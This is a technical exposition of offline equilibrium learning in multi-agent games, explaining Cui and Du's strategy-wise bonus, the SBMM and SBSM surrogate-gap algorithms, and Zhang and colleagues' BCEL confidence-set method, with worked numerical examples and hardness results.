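Suppose we want a lower bound on the average of 100 unknown means and have 100 observations of each, all between 0 and 1. With $\delta=0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality puts each estimated mean within 0.136 of the truth. If we lower every estimate by 0.136 and average the results, the bound is 0.136 below the average estimate. If we instead apply the inequality once to all 10,000 observations, the bound is only 0.0136 below it. With $k$ means and $n$ observations in total, the two margins are of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ and $1/\sqrt n$. The first bound is looser because it allows for all the estimates being too high at once, whereas independent errors partly cancel.

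This makes little difference to a single decision-maker, who always has a deterministic optimal policy. In a game, all players may have to randomize in equilibrium, in which case $k$ is the number of joint actions.

### The new bonus

The log contains $n$ independent tuples for each step. Let $\mathcal K_h(s)$ be the set of joint actions that it contains for state $s$ at step $h$, and $n_h(s,a,b)$ the number of times each occurs. If two players mix according to $\mu$ and $\nu$ in that state, the point-wise bonus is

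$$b_h^{\text{point}}(s,\mu,\nu)=H\sum_{(a,b)\in\mathcal K_h(s)}\mu(a)\nu(b)\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{n_h(s,a,b)}},$$

and the strategy-wise bonus is

$$b_h(s,\mu,\nu)=H\sqrt{\iota\,\log\mathcal N(\Pi)\sum_{(a,b)\in\mathcal K_h(s)}\frac{\mu(a)^2\nu(b)^2}{n_h(s,a,b)}}+\frac{\sqrt\iota}{n}.$$

Both contain the logarithmic factor $\iota=32\log(2ABSHn/\delta)$. The sum under the square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality for weighted sums. Each of the $n_h(s,a,b)$ logged plays of $(a,b)$ has weight $\mu(a)\nu(b)/n_h(s,a,b)$ in the estimate, and the margin of error is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

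The factor $\log\mathcal N(\Pi)$ appears because the learner chooses a policy after seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality applies to one policy fixed in advance, but the learner searches a class $\Pi$ that may contain infinitely many. Cui and Du therefore lay a finite grid over the mixed strategies, apply the inequality to every grid point, and show that the error changes little between a strategy and the nearest grid point. The covering number $\mathcal N(\Pi)$ is the number of grid points, calculated by multiplying the players' grid sizes in each state at each step and adding up the products. For a player with $A$ actions, a grid with spacing $\epsilon$ needs at most $(3A/\epsilon)^A$ points. The logarithm of the covering number therefore grows with the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product.

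Suppose two players each choose uniformly among ten actions, and the log contains each of the 100 joint actions $N$ times. The point-wise bonus is $H\sqrt{\iota/N}$. Without the covering term, the strategy-wise bonus is $H\sqrt{100\cdot0.01^2\,\iota/N}$ (ignoring the tiny last term), which is ten times smaller. If we set $\log\mathcal N(\Pi)$ to $A+B=20$, as the paper's simplified rates do, the strategy-wise bonus is only $10/\sqrt{20}\approx2.2$ times smaller.

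The full bound on $\log\mathcal N(\Pi)$ also has a factor of $\log(3A/\epsilon)$ for each action, and Cui and Du use a very fine grid. The table shows how many times larger the point-wise bonus is when every player chooses each action with equal probability in a game with one state, ten steps and 100 logged plays of each joint action per step.

| Game | Joint actions | No covering term | $\log\mathcal N(\Pi)$ = sum of action counts | Full covering bound |
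|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 10 actions each | 100 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 players, 4 actions each | 1,024 | 32 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 players, 4 actions each | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 162 | 23 |

With two players and ten actions each, the new bonus is about two and a half times as large as the old one. With two players, it becomes smaller only when each has more than about 90 actions. With ten players, it is far smaller than the old one.

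A smaller policy class also shrinks the new bonus. For a finite class and $m$ players, $\log\mathcal N(\Pi)$ is at most $m\log|\Pi|+\log(SH)$. If the two players with ten actions consider only a thousand joint policies, this bound is about 16, and the new bonus is 2.5 times smaller than the old one. The class need not contain the equilibrium. If it doesn't, the learner competes with the policy in $\Pi$ that best combines a small gap with good coverage.

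### Zero-sum games

For a fixed $\nu$, the main term of the bonus has the form $\sqrt{\sum_a w_a\,\mu(a)^2}$, a weighted length of the vector $\mu$. Lengths are convex, so the bonus for a mixture of two strategies is never larger than the average of their bonuses. It is usually smaller, because a mixture draws on more data. If player 1 mixes evenly between two actions with equal counts, the main term is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$ than for either action alone.

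The pessimistic value is an expected estimate, which is linear in each player's strategy, minus this convex bonus, so it is concave in $\mu$ and also in $\nu$. A concave function on a set of mixtures takes its minimum at a corner, where all the probability is on one action. The learner can therefore find the worst response to $\mu$ by checking only player 2's $B$ actions.

But concavity in both strategies means that the pessimistic game may have no equilibrium. Suppose each player has two actions, player 1 gets 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise, and the bonus for any single cell is 0.1. If player 1 commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to mix evenly. Player 2 responds with a single action, the bonus is 0.07, and the pessimistic value is 0.43. If player 2 commits first, both mix evenly, the bonus is 0.05, and the value is 0.45. This game has no equilibrium, because if it had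 one, the value would be the same whichever player committed first.

Cui and Du's algorithm for zero-sum games, SBMM (Strategy-wise Bonus + MaxiMin optimization), therefore solves a maximin problem at each state and step. For player 1, it maximizes the lowest pessimistic value over player 2's actions, and for player 2 it solves the mirrored problem. This suffices for the PNVI proof, which only requires player 1 to do well against the worst response. The minimum of $B$ concave functions is concave, so gradient methods find its maximum efficiently. As with PNVI, the difference between the upper and lower values at the initial state is a gap certificate. If the user stops the optimization early, the certificate gets looser but remains valid, because the minimum over player 2's actions is still exact.

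The gap is of order $\sqrt{C^*H^4S(A+B)/n}$, up to logarithms. Yan and colleagues note that the required sample size is at least a factor of $H$ above the theoretical limit. Since their point-wise bonuses also achieve the $A+B$ scaling, two-player games do not really need the new bonus. It matters more with more players. If one of five players deviates to a fixed action, the other four still mix, and with four actions each they can produce 256 joint actions.

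### The surrogate gap

In a zero-sum game, player 2's pessimistic value is also an upper bound on what player 1 could earn by deviating. In a general-sum game, one player's possible losses imply nothing about another's possible gains, so the learner must estimate each player's best deviation separately. For every product policy $\pi$ and player $j$, Cui and Du compute two values, working backwards from the last step. The pessimistic value of the policy is

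$$\underline V_{h,j}^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf a\sim\pi_h}\big[\hat r_{h,j}+\hat P_h\underline V_{h+1,j}^{\pi}\big]-b_h(s,\pi_h),$$

and the optimistic value of the best response is

$$\overline V_{h,j}^{*,\pi_{-j}}(s)=\max_{a_j}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\mathbf a_{-j}\sim\pi_{h,-j}}\big[\hat r_{h,j}+\hat P_h\overline V_{h+1,j}^{*,\pi_{-j}}+H\,\mathbb 1\{\mathbf a\notin\mathcal K_h(s)\}\big]+b_h(s,a_j,\pi_{h,-j})\Big\}.$$

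The algorithm clips the values from both formulas to the possible range, from 0 to $H-h+1$. Joint actions missing from the log have $\hat r=0$ and $\hat P=0$, so they count as worth 0 in the first formula and $H$ in the second. The maximum runs over single actions because the bonus is convex and a convex function takes its maximum at a corner.

The bonus is the same as the one above, except that $\pi_h(\mathbf a\mid s)^2$ replaces $\mu(a)^2\nu(b)^2$, $16\,m\prod_jA_j$ replaces $2AB$ in $\iota$, and there is an additional factor of $S$ under the root. This factor comes from covering all functions on $S$ states, because the bound must hold for the next-step values of all policies at once. SBMM evaluates only one lower and one upper value function for the next step, so it doesn't need the factor.

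The surrogate gap is the total of the optimistic values minus the total of the pessimistic ones:

$$U(\pi)=\sum_{j=1}^m\overline V_{1,j}^{*,\pi_{-j}}(s_1)\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^m\underline V_{1,j}^{\pi}(s_1).$$

The algorithm SBSM (Strategy-wise Bonus + Surrogate Minimization) returns the policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest $U(\pi)$.

To see that $U$ bounds the gap, suppose $\Pi$ contains all product policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bonuses exceed the estimation errors for all policies, players, states and steps at once. By induction from the last step, $\overline V_{1,j}^{*,\pi_{-j}}$ is then at least what player $j$ can earn by deviating, and $\underline V_{1,j}^\pi$ is at most what player $j$ earns under $\pi$. The gap is the sum of the players' gains from deviating, so subtracting and summing over players gives $\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)\le U(\pi)$. This bound holds for every policy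 at once, so it also holds for a policy chosen using the data. It requires no coverage assumption, which makes $U(\hat\pi)$ a gap certificate.

In the low game from the earlier sections, for example, the log lacks $(a_2,b_2)$, the estimates for the other cells are correct, and each logged cell has a bonus of 0.1. The surrogate for the pure pairs is as follows.

| Pair | Bound on player 1's gain | Bound on player 2's gain | $U$ | True gap |
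|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a_1,b_1)$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| $(a_1,b_2)$ | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| $(a_2,b_1)$ | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| $(a_2,b_2)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.75 |

If $\Pi$ contains just these four pairs, SBSM returns the equilibrium, $(a_1,b_1)$. PNVI's certificate for the same pair was 0.20, half the surrogate's bound. PNVI uses the fact that the two players' values for the pair cancel in a zero-sum game. The surrogate instead subtracts a separate pessimistic value for each player, which adds the width of the pair's own confidence interval.

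### Why an offline method needs optimism

Cui and Du write that, to their knowledge, no offline algorithm had used optimism before. Pessimism is enough for a single agent because every candidate policy is compared with the same benchmark, the value of the best policy. In a game, the benchmark is the value of the best response, which changes with the candidate.

Suppose a log contains only one joint action. If the learner valued deviations pessimistically, it would treat all of them as worthless and conclude that the logged joint action is an equilibrium. If it values them optimistically, it assigns each player a large possible gain from deviating. Optimism about deviations therefore produces a cautious, high estimate of the gap, which steers the learner away from policies whose deviations the log does not cover.

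### From the surrogate to a guarantee

The minimizer's surrogate is no larger than that of a Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$, whose true gap is zero. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\le U(\hat\pi)\le U(\pi^*)\le\sum_{j=1}^m\mathbb E_{\pi_j',\pi^*_{-j}}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H\hat b_h\Big]+m\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H\hat b_h\Big],$$

where $\pi_j'$ is player $j$'s optimistic best response to $\pi^*_{-j}$, and $\hat b_h$ is twice the bonus plus $H$ times the probability of a joint action missing from the log. The last inequality holds because each value is off by at most the sum of these terms along its own path of play. The expectations involve only the equilibrium and unilateral deviations from it, so unilateral coverage is enough to control them.

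Let $\hat C$ be the unilateral coefficient of $\pi^*$, calculated with the log's actual frequencies instead of the logging distribution. If it is finite, no relevant joint action is missing. Write $d(s,\mathbf a)$ for the probability that a deviation reaches $(s,\mathbf a)$ at step $h$, so that $d(s,\mathbf a)\le\hat C\,n_h(s,\mathbf a)/n$. Apart from its small last term, the expected bonus at that step is then

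$$\sum_sH\sqrt{S\log\mathcal N(\Pi)\,\iota\sum_{\mathbf a}\frac{d(s,\mathbf a)^2}{n_h(s,\mathbf a)}}\ \le\ \sum_sH\sqrt{\frac{S\log\mathcal N(\Pi)\,\iota\,\hat C}{n}\sum_{\mathbf a}d(s,\mathbf a)}\ \le\ HS\sqrt{\frac{\hat C\log\mathcal N(\Pi)\,\iota}{n}}.$$

The inner sum in the middle expression is just the probability of reaching $s$, so the number of joint actions drops out. Adding up steps and players gives

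$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 4mH^2S\sqrt{\frac{\hat C\log\mathcal N(\Pi)\,\iota}{n}}.$$

Cui and Du summarize this as a gap of order $\sqrt{\hat CH^4S^2\sum_jA_j/n}$, with the sum of the action counts in place of their product. For ten players with four actions each, that is 40 instead of 1,048,576. They leave out the factor $m$ in front of the root and the logarithm of the number of joint actions in $\iota$, which also grows linearly with $m$. For a fixed coefficient and a fixed number of actions per player, the required sample size in the full theorem therefore grows roughly as $m^4$, which is still polynomial but faster than the linear growth in the summary.

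The constants are large. In the earlier one-step example with five players and a log containing only one pure equilibrium and its single deviations, $\hat C=16$. With $\delta=0.05$, the guarantee falls below the trivial bound of 5 only after about 250 million plays. If the learner knows that there is a pure equilibrium and searches only pure policies, $\log\mathcal N(\Pi)$ drops from about 900 to 7, and 1.6 million plays are enough to beat the trivial bound.

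### Where the exponential cost went

*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) credits the strategy-wise approach with "effectively breaking" the curse of multiagents, the exponential growth of the joint action space with the number of players. This is true of the bound for a given $\hat C$. But $\hat C$ is finite only under unilateral coverage, and if ten players mix evenly over four actions, the log must then contain all 1,048,576 joint actions. Cui and Du also give a version of the theorem that uses the logging distribution, but it requires $n$ to be at least

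$$\frac{8\log\big(SH\prod_jA_j/\delta\big)}{p_{\min}},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability of any state and joint action in the logging distribution. For a uniform log of a one-step game with these ten players, this is about 140 million plays.

These requirements also explain why the bounds are consistent with known impossibility results. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, considers algorithms that can look up any entry in the payoff tables of a game with $m$ players and two actions each. For some constant accuracy, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium requires a number of lookups exponential in $m$, even for randomized algorithms. Cui and Du answer that their assumptions about the dataset provide additional information about the equilibrium.

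Someone who can look up payoffs could create a log that is uniform over all $2^m$ joint actions. If the equilibrium is pure, the log's coefficient is $2^m$. If all players mix evenly in equilibrium, the coefficient is only 2, but the log has to contain all $2^m$ joint actions. For a pure equilibrium, a log of only $m+1$ joint actions can have a small coefficient, but choosing them requires knowing the equilibrium.

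### Why the minimizer is hard to find

The surrogate $U$ can be hard to minimize even with good data. In the worst case, SBSM has to check every policy in $\Pi$. With unlimited data on all joint actions, the bonuses vanish and $U(\pi)$ equals the true gap. An efficient algorithm for minimizing $U$ would therefore also efficiently find Nash equilibria in games with known payoffs, which is a PPAD-hard problem.

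Cui and Du support this with a theorem by Daskalakis. That theorem is about relative approximation, according to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023), whereas the equilibrium gap is an absolute difference. Absolute approximation can also be hard. In two-player games with $r$ actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, finding a $1/r$-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) derives its own hardness result from this theorem. For a constant accuracy that does not shrink with $r$, an algorithm runs in $r^{O(\log r)}$ time, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential. Rubinstein proves that this is essentially the best possible for some constant accuracy, assuming a conjecture about the hardness of PPAD problems. For games with many players, *Inapproximability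 of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) shows that finding an equilibrium to constant accuracy is PPAD-complete even when each player has only two actions and interacts with at most three others.

Evaluating $U$ for one given policy is much easier. It takes one backward pass per player for the policy's own value and another for the best response. The sums only need to run over logged joint actions, because all missing ones have the same value and the algorithm can group them by their total probability. A user can therefore search for a policy with any heuristic and then compute its certificate. The search may miss the best policy, but the certificate is valid for any product policy the search returns. Zhang and colleagues later extended the surrogate to general value-function classes, where counting visits is no longer possible.

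## Confidence sets over general value-function classes (2023)

The certificates described so far rely on visit counts or known linear features. Zhang and colleagues extend them to general value-function classes with an algorithm called Bellman-Consistent Equilibrium Learning (BCEL). Like the surrogate, BCEL values deviations optimistically and the candidate policy pessimistically, but it gets both values from confidence sets of functions instead of bonuses.

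### One definition for three equilibria

BCEL starts from a class $\Pi$ of candidate joint policies, and $\Pi_i$ is the set of policies that player $i$ uses in these candidates. A response mapping takes each candidate $\pi$ to the set $\Pi_i^\dagger(\pi)$ of joint policies that player $i$ can produce by deviating alone. The three equilibrium concepts differ only in this mapping and in the candidates they allow.

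| Equilibrium | Candidates | What player $i$ can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Product policies | Switch to any policy in $\Pi_i$ |
| Coarse correlated | All joint policies | Switch to any policy in $\Pi_i$, ignoring the recommendation |
| Correlated | All joint policies | Change each recommended action by a rule from a chosen set $\Phi_i$ |

The in-class gap, written $\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)$ below, is the equilibrium gap with each player limited to these deviations.

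In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, where the mediator never recommends the same move to both players, the gap is 0 under the coarse mapping, since each player can switch only to one of three fixed moves. The correlated mapping allows each player $3^3=27$ rules for replacing the recommended move. The rule that replaces rock with scissors, paper with rock, and scissors with paper raises the gap to 1/2.

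A deviation outside the class could gain more than the in-class gap. If it can gain at most $\varepsilon_\Pi$ more, adding $\varepsilon_\Pi$ to a bound on the in-class gap gives a bound on the full gap.

To bound the gap, the learner has to evaluate the deviations as well as the candidates. Zhang and colleagues collect both in the extended class

$$\Pi_i^{\text{ext}}=\Pi\cup\bigcup_{\pi\in\Pi}\Pi_i^\dagger(\pi),$$

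and write $\Pi^{\text{ext}}$ for the union over players. If $\Pi$ consists of two pairs, $(\mu_1,\nu_1)$ and $(\mu_2,\nu_2)$, the extended class also contains $(\mu_2,\nu_1)$ and $(\mu_1,\nu_2)$. A million pairs with no policy in common lead to $10^{12}$ combinations. If $\Pi$ already contains every combination of the players' policies, the extended class for Nash equilibria is no larger than $\Pi$.

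### The algorithm

Each player $i$ has a value-function class $\mathcal F_i$ whose members take values between 0 and $V_{\max}$. BCEL takes the logged data, these classes, a threshold $\beta$ and the type of equilibrium as input, and proceeds as follows.

1. For each player $i$ and each policy $\pi$ in $\Pi_i^{\text{ext}}$, form the confidence set $\mathcal F_i^{\pi}=\{f\in\mathcal F_i:\mathcal E_i(f,\pi)\le\beta\}$. Here $\mathcal E_i$ is the corrected Bellman loss from the single-agent method, computed with player $i$'s logged rewards.
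2. For each deviation $\pi^\dagger$, take the highest prediction in its set, $\overline V_i^{\pi^\dagger}=\max_{f\in\mathcal F_i^{\pi^\dagger}}f(s_0,\pi^\dagger)$.
3. For each candidate $\pi$, take the lowest prediction in its set, $\underline V_i^{\pi}=\min_{f\in\mathcal F_i^{\pi}}f(s_0,\pi)$.
4. Compute the estimated gap of each candidate,
$$\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi)=\max_i\Big[\max_{\pi^\dagger\in\Pi_i^\dagger(\pi)}\overline V_i^{\pi^\dagger}-\underline V_i^{\pi}\Big].$$
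5. Return the candidate with the smallest estimated gap.

A single logged dataset is enough to compute the loss for every player and policy, because the policy enters the loss only through $f(s',\pi)$, the average prediction over the joint actions that $\pi$ picks in the next state. The learner can recompute this average for any deviation.

The low and high games from the discussion of coverage illustrate the algorithm. In both games, the payoffs are 0.25 for $(a_1,b_1)$, 0.5 for $(a_1,b_2)$ and 0.75 for $(a_2,b_2)$. The remaining pair, $(a_2,b_1)$, is missing from the log and is worth 0 in the low game and 1 in the high game. Suppose the class contains all payoff tables with entries between 0 and 1, the candidates are the four pure action pairs, and the log is so long that sampling error disappears. Each confidence set then fixes the three logged entries and leaves the fourth open. Each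 gap below is the largest gain any one player can get by deviating, not the sum of the players' gains.

| Pair | Estimated gap | True gap, low game | True gap, high game |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a_1,b_1)$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| $(a_1,b_2)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $(a_2,b_1)$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $(a_2,b_2)$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

BCEL returns $(a_1,b_2)$. Its estimated gap for this pair is exact, and its estimates for $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$ are the lowest values that are valid in both games. The estimate for $(a_2,b_1)$ is too high because BCEL counts keeping the current policy as a possible deviation. It then uses 1 for the missing entry when evaluating the deviation and 0 when evaluating the candidate, although no single game has both values. For product policies, the estimated gap is therefore at least the width of the candidate's confidence interval.

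### The threshold

Zhang and colleagues set

$$\beta=\frac{80\,V_{\max}^2\,L}{n}+30\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F},\qquad L=\ln\frac{|\mathcal F||\Pi^{\text{ext}}|}{\delta},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the union of the players' classes and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ measures how far they are from realizability. The threshold has to be high enough for the true Q-function of every policy to pass the test. Its Bellman error is zero, but its corrected loss on a finite log is usually positive, because some other function happens to fit the noisy targets better.

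To see how much better, suppose that realizability holds exactly, so $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}=0$. Let $g$ be another function in the class, and let $x$ be its root-mean-square distance from the true Q-function under the logging distribution. On average, $g$ fits the targets worse by $x^2$. Bernstein's inequality limits how much luck can improve its relative fit, and the two effects together give

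$$\mathcal E_i(Q_i^\pi,\pi)\ \le\ \max_x\Big\{-x^2+2\sqrt2\,V_{\max}\,x\sqrt{\frac Ln}+\frac{4V_{\max}^2L}{3n}\Big\}=\frac{10}{3}\cdot\frac{V_{\max}^2L}{n}.$$

The factor $V_{\max}^2$ appears because the squared errors can be as large as $V_{\max}^2$. The bound shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ because a function far from the truth fits much worse on average, and chance can improve the fit of a function close to the truth only slightly.

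The logarithm is the price of making many comparisons at once. For every policy, the true Q-function must hold its own against every $g$ in the class. If each of these $|\mathcal F||\Pi^{\text{ext}}|$ comparisons fails with probability at most $\delta/(|\mathcal F||\Pi^{\text{ext}}|)$, the chance that any fails is at most $\delta$. (If all $m$ players use the same class, the count needs another factor of $m$, which adds $\ln m$ to $L$.)

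The count of policies has to include deviations because the estimated gap is too low if the confidence set of the most profitable deviation excludes its true Q-function. The policy BCEL will return is not known in advance, so the bound has to hold for the best responses to every candidate. $L$ grows only logarithmically with the number of policies. With a million functions, a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, increasing the number of policies from $10^6$ to $10^{12}$ raises $L$ from 30.6 to 44.4, so the statistical part of the threshold grows by 45%.

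For validity alone, the count could be much smaller, because the union bound need only cover the candidates and each player's best response to each of them, a total of $(m+1)|\Pi|$ policies. The game determines these policies before the data are drawn, so the union bound can cover them even though the learner cannot identify them. The proof that the intervals are narrow needs all the deviations.

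The term $30\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ accounts for a class that contains only approximations of the true value function. Even on an infinite log, the best approximation can have a positive corrected loss, so the test might exclude it without this term. Unlike the statistical term, it does not shrink with more data. If the best approximation has a root Bellman error of 0.1, then $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}=0.01$ and the threshold never falls below 0.3.

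The constants 80 and 30 are rough, and the single-agent version by Xie and colleagues has 139 and 39. The 80 is far above the $10/3$ derived here because Zhang and colleagues' proof also handles approximate realizability and rounds up several times. But the concentration inequality behind it covers triples of functions while counting $|\mathcal F|$ only once in its logarithm. Counting every triple would nearly double the logarithm for a class of a million functions and a million policies. Anyone who wants a certificate for a real dataset should therefore rederive the constant.

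### Why the estimated gap is valid

The appendix of Zhang and colleagues proves that the estimated gap is an upper bound in four steps:

- With probability at least $1-\delta$, every confidence set contains the best approximation to its policy's Q-function. This is what the threshold is for.
- By the telescoping identity, the approximation's prediction at the initial state differs from the policy's true value by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}/(1-\gamma)$.
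- The highest prediction in the set is at least as high as the approximation's, and the lowest is at least as low. So $\overline V_i^{\pi^\dagger}$ can fall below the deviation's true value by at most this amount, and $\underline V_i^\pi$ can exceed the candidate's true value by at most the same amount.
- Subtracting and taking the maximum over deviations and players gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)\ \le\ \widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi)+\frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi.$$

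These steps do not assume coverage or completeness. If the log contains no information about a deviation, its confidence set contains functions with very different predictions, and the estimated gap is large but still correct. The bound also holds for all candidates at once, and if $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is known, the right-hand side of the bound is a gap certificate.

### Realizability cannot be checked from the log

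The proof assumes realizability, which is demanding here. Each player's value-function class must contain, at least approximately, the Q-function of every policy in that player's extended policy class. The approximation must also have a small Bellman error under the occupancy of all those policies, including ones that go where the log has no data.

The low and high games show how this can fail unnoticed. If the user replaces the class of all payoff tables with the class of additive tables, in which each entry is the sum of a row number and a column number, exactly one table in the class matches the three logged entries. Its value for the missing entry is $0.25+0.75-0.5=0.5$. If the user also assumes $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}=0$, every confidence set shrinks to this table as the log grows. BCEL then returns $(a_2,b_1)$ with an estimated gap of 0, although the true gap is 0.25 in both games.

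No test on the log can detect the mistake, because the class fits every logged payoff exactly. In both games, the best additive table is off by 0.125 at every entry, so $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}=0.125^2$. Someone who knew this would raise the threshold and add a slack of $2\cdot0.125=0.25$ to the estimated gap (there is only one step, so $\gamma=0$). But the log is equally compatible with a game whose missing entry is 0.5, where the additive class is exactly right.

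In supervised learning, a holdout set measures a classifier's error without any assumption about the class it came from. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes importance sampling as the closest counterpart for policies. It weights each logged episode by how much more likely the policy is to take the episode's actions than the logging policy was. This requires no value functions, but the number of episodes needed can grow like $C^H$, where $C$ is the largest ratio of action probabilities at any step and $H$ is the number of steps. If two players with four actions each choose uniformly in the log, a deterministic joint policy has a ratio of 16 per step, which over ten steps becomes $16^{10}$, or about a trillion. Importance sampling also can't evaluate a joint action that never occurs in the log, such as $(a_2,b_1)$.

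### What completeness adds

Without completeness, the confidence sets still contain the true Q-functions, but they may also contain functions that are badly wrong. The corrected loss subtracts the smallest loss that any function in the class achieves on the targets of $f$. If the class lacks the ideal predictor $\mathcal T_i^\pi f$, this subtracts too much, so the corrected loss can be small even when $f$ is badly wrong.

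An example with one policy and no randomness shows this. State A gives reward 0 and leads to state B, which gives reward 1 and ends the episode. With $\gamma=0.9$, the true values are 0.9 at A and 1 at B. State A makes up 60% of the log, and the function class contains the true value function and one that is zero everywhere.

- The targets of the zero function are 0 at A and 1 at B, so its own loss on them is $0.4\cdot1^2=0.4$.
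- The true function's loss on the same targets is $0.6\cdot0.9^2=0.486$.
- The smaller of these is 0.4, so the zero function's corrected loss is $0.4-0.4=0$.

The zero function therefore stays in the confidence set however long the log is, and the interval for the value at A is 0 to 0.9. This interval is valid, since it contains the true value of 0.9, but useless. If the class also includes a third function, with value 0 at A and 1 at B, that function fits the zero function's targets perfectly, so the zero function's corrected loss rises to 0.4. The third function has a corrected loss of 0.486, because the true function fits its targets perfectly. With enough data, only the true function remains, so in this case the larger class gives a narrower interval.

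Realizability and coverage are not enough in general. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that they do not guarantee learning from a reasonable amount of data, even with a single agent and a function class that contains the Q-function of every policy. If the estimated gap were always small under these conditions, minimizing it would reliably produce a good policy, which would contradict this theorem.

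### How large the bound is

Coverage and completeness together limit how much the estimated gap exceeds the true one. As in the single-agent analysis, each prediction at the initial state is off by at most $\sqrt{\mathscr C}/(1-\gamma)$ times the value function's root Bellman error under the log, where $\mathscr C$ is the Bellman-error ratio. Completeness keeps that Bellman error small. The estimated gap contains two such prediction errors, one for the deviation and one for the candidate.

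The table uses $V_{\max}=10$, $\gamma=0.9$, a million functions, a million policies in the extended class, $\delta=0.05$ and exact realizability, which give $L=30.6$ and $\beta$ of about $245{,}000/n$. It also assumes perfect coverage, $\mathscr C=1$. The last column uses the proof's full bound on the root Bellman error, which is $\sqrt\beta+8V_{\max}\sqrt{L/n}$ if completeness is exact.

| Tuples | $\beta$ | $\sqrt\beta$ | $\sqrt\beta/(1-\gamma)$ | Full bound on one prediction's error |
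|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.245 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 100 million | 0.00245 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.94 |

With a million tuples, two errors of 5 add up to 10, which is no better than the trivial bound $V_{\max}$. With 100 million tuples, the errors add up to 1, or 1.9 with the full bound. A Bellman-error ratio of 16 would multiply these figures by four.

This is partly a weakness of the test and not just the result of a loose proof. A function that is too high by $c$ at every state and joint action has a Bellman error of only $(1-\gamma)c=0.1c$, because its prediction for the next state is also too high. With a million tuples, a function that is too high by almost 5 everywhere can therefore pass. The interval is that wide if the class contains such functions, but otherwise the computed gap can be much smaller than the table suggests.

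The constant in the threshold matters just as much. When realizability is exact, $10/3$ is enough for validity, and using it in place of 80 lowers $\sqrt\beta/(1-\gamma)$ from 5 to about 1 for a million tuples. Constants don't change the rate in a learning guarantee, but they directly affect the number the user gets from a certificate.

### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a small change to BCEL lets the algorithm choose each player's policy separately. Suppose that $\Pi$ contains every combination of the policies $\mu$ available to player 1 and the policies $\nu$ available to player 2. Let $V^{\mu,\nu}$ be player 1's value, which player 2 wants to be low, and replace the largest gain in the objective with the sum of the two gains. The pair's own value cancels in this sum, leaving the duality gap. Applying the confidence bounds after this cancellation gives

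$$\max_{\mu^\dagger}V^{\mu^\dagger,\nu}-\min_{\nu^\dagger}V^{\mu,\nu^\dagger}\ \le\ \max_{\mu^\dagger}\overline V^{\mu^\dagger,\nu}-\min_{\nu^\dagger}\underline V^{\mu,\nu^\dagger}.$$

On the right, the maximum depends only on $\nu$ and the minimum only on $\mu$. The learner can therefore minimize the bound by solving two independent problems:

$$\hat\mu=\arg\max_\mu\min_{\nu^\dagger}\underline V^{\mu,\nu^\dagger},\qquad \hat\nu=\arg\min_\nu\max_{\mu^\dagger}\overline V^{\mu^\dagger,\nu}.$$

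Each player chooses a policy against the worst-case opponent under cautious estimates, as in Cui and Du's zero-sum algorithms. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that BCEL rests on the same principle as those algorithms, although it appears to choose both policies jointly.

In the game with the missing entry, if the function class contains all payoff tables, player 1 is guaranteed at least 0.25 from $a_1$ and at least 0 from $a_2$, so $\hat\mu=a_1$. Player 2 could lose as much as 1 with $b_1$ but at most 0.75 with $b_2$, so $\hat\nu=b_2$. BCEL chose the same pair. The bound on the duality gap is $0.75-0.25=0.5$, which is exact in both games.

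### Why BCEL is not a practical procedure

Zhang and colleagues describe their results as information-theoretic, meaning that they show what the data make possible with unlimited computation. For each policy in the extended class, BCEL searches the value-function class under a constraint that itself contains a minimization. In the numerical example, direct enumeration requires computing a million times a million losses for each of a million policies. With 100 million tuples, that makes $10^{26}$ squared errors per player, which would take more than three years on a machine that computes $10^{18}$ per second. Better optimization could avoid some of this work, but minimizing the estimated gap for Nash equilibria is PPAD-hard for the same reason as minimizing Cui and Du's surrogate.

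As with the surrogate, the user can safely search for a candidate with any heuristic. The minimization inside the corrected loss can also stop early, because the test then subtracts too much and the confidence sets only get larger. But neither the search for the highest prediction over deviations and functions nor the search for the candidate's lowest prediction can safely stop early. If either misses the extreme value, the computed gap can be smaller than the true gap. A practical certificate would need a proven upper bound on the highest prediction and a proven lower bound on the lowest one. Training a network to find a good deviation does not provide that upper bound.

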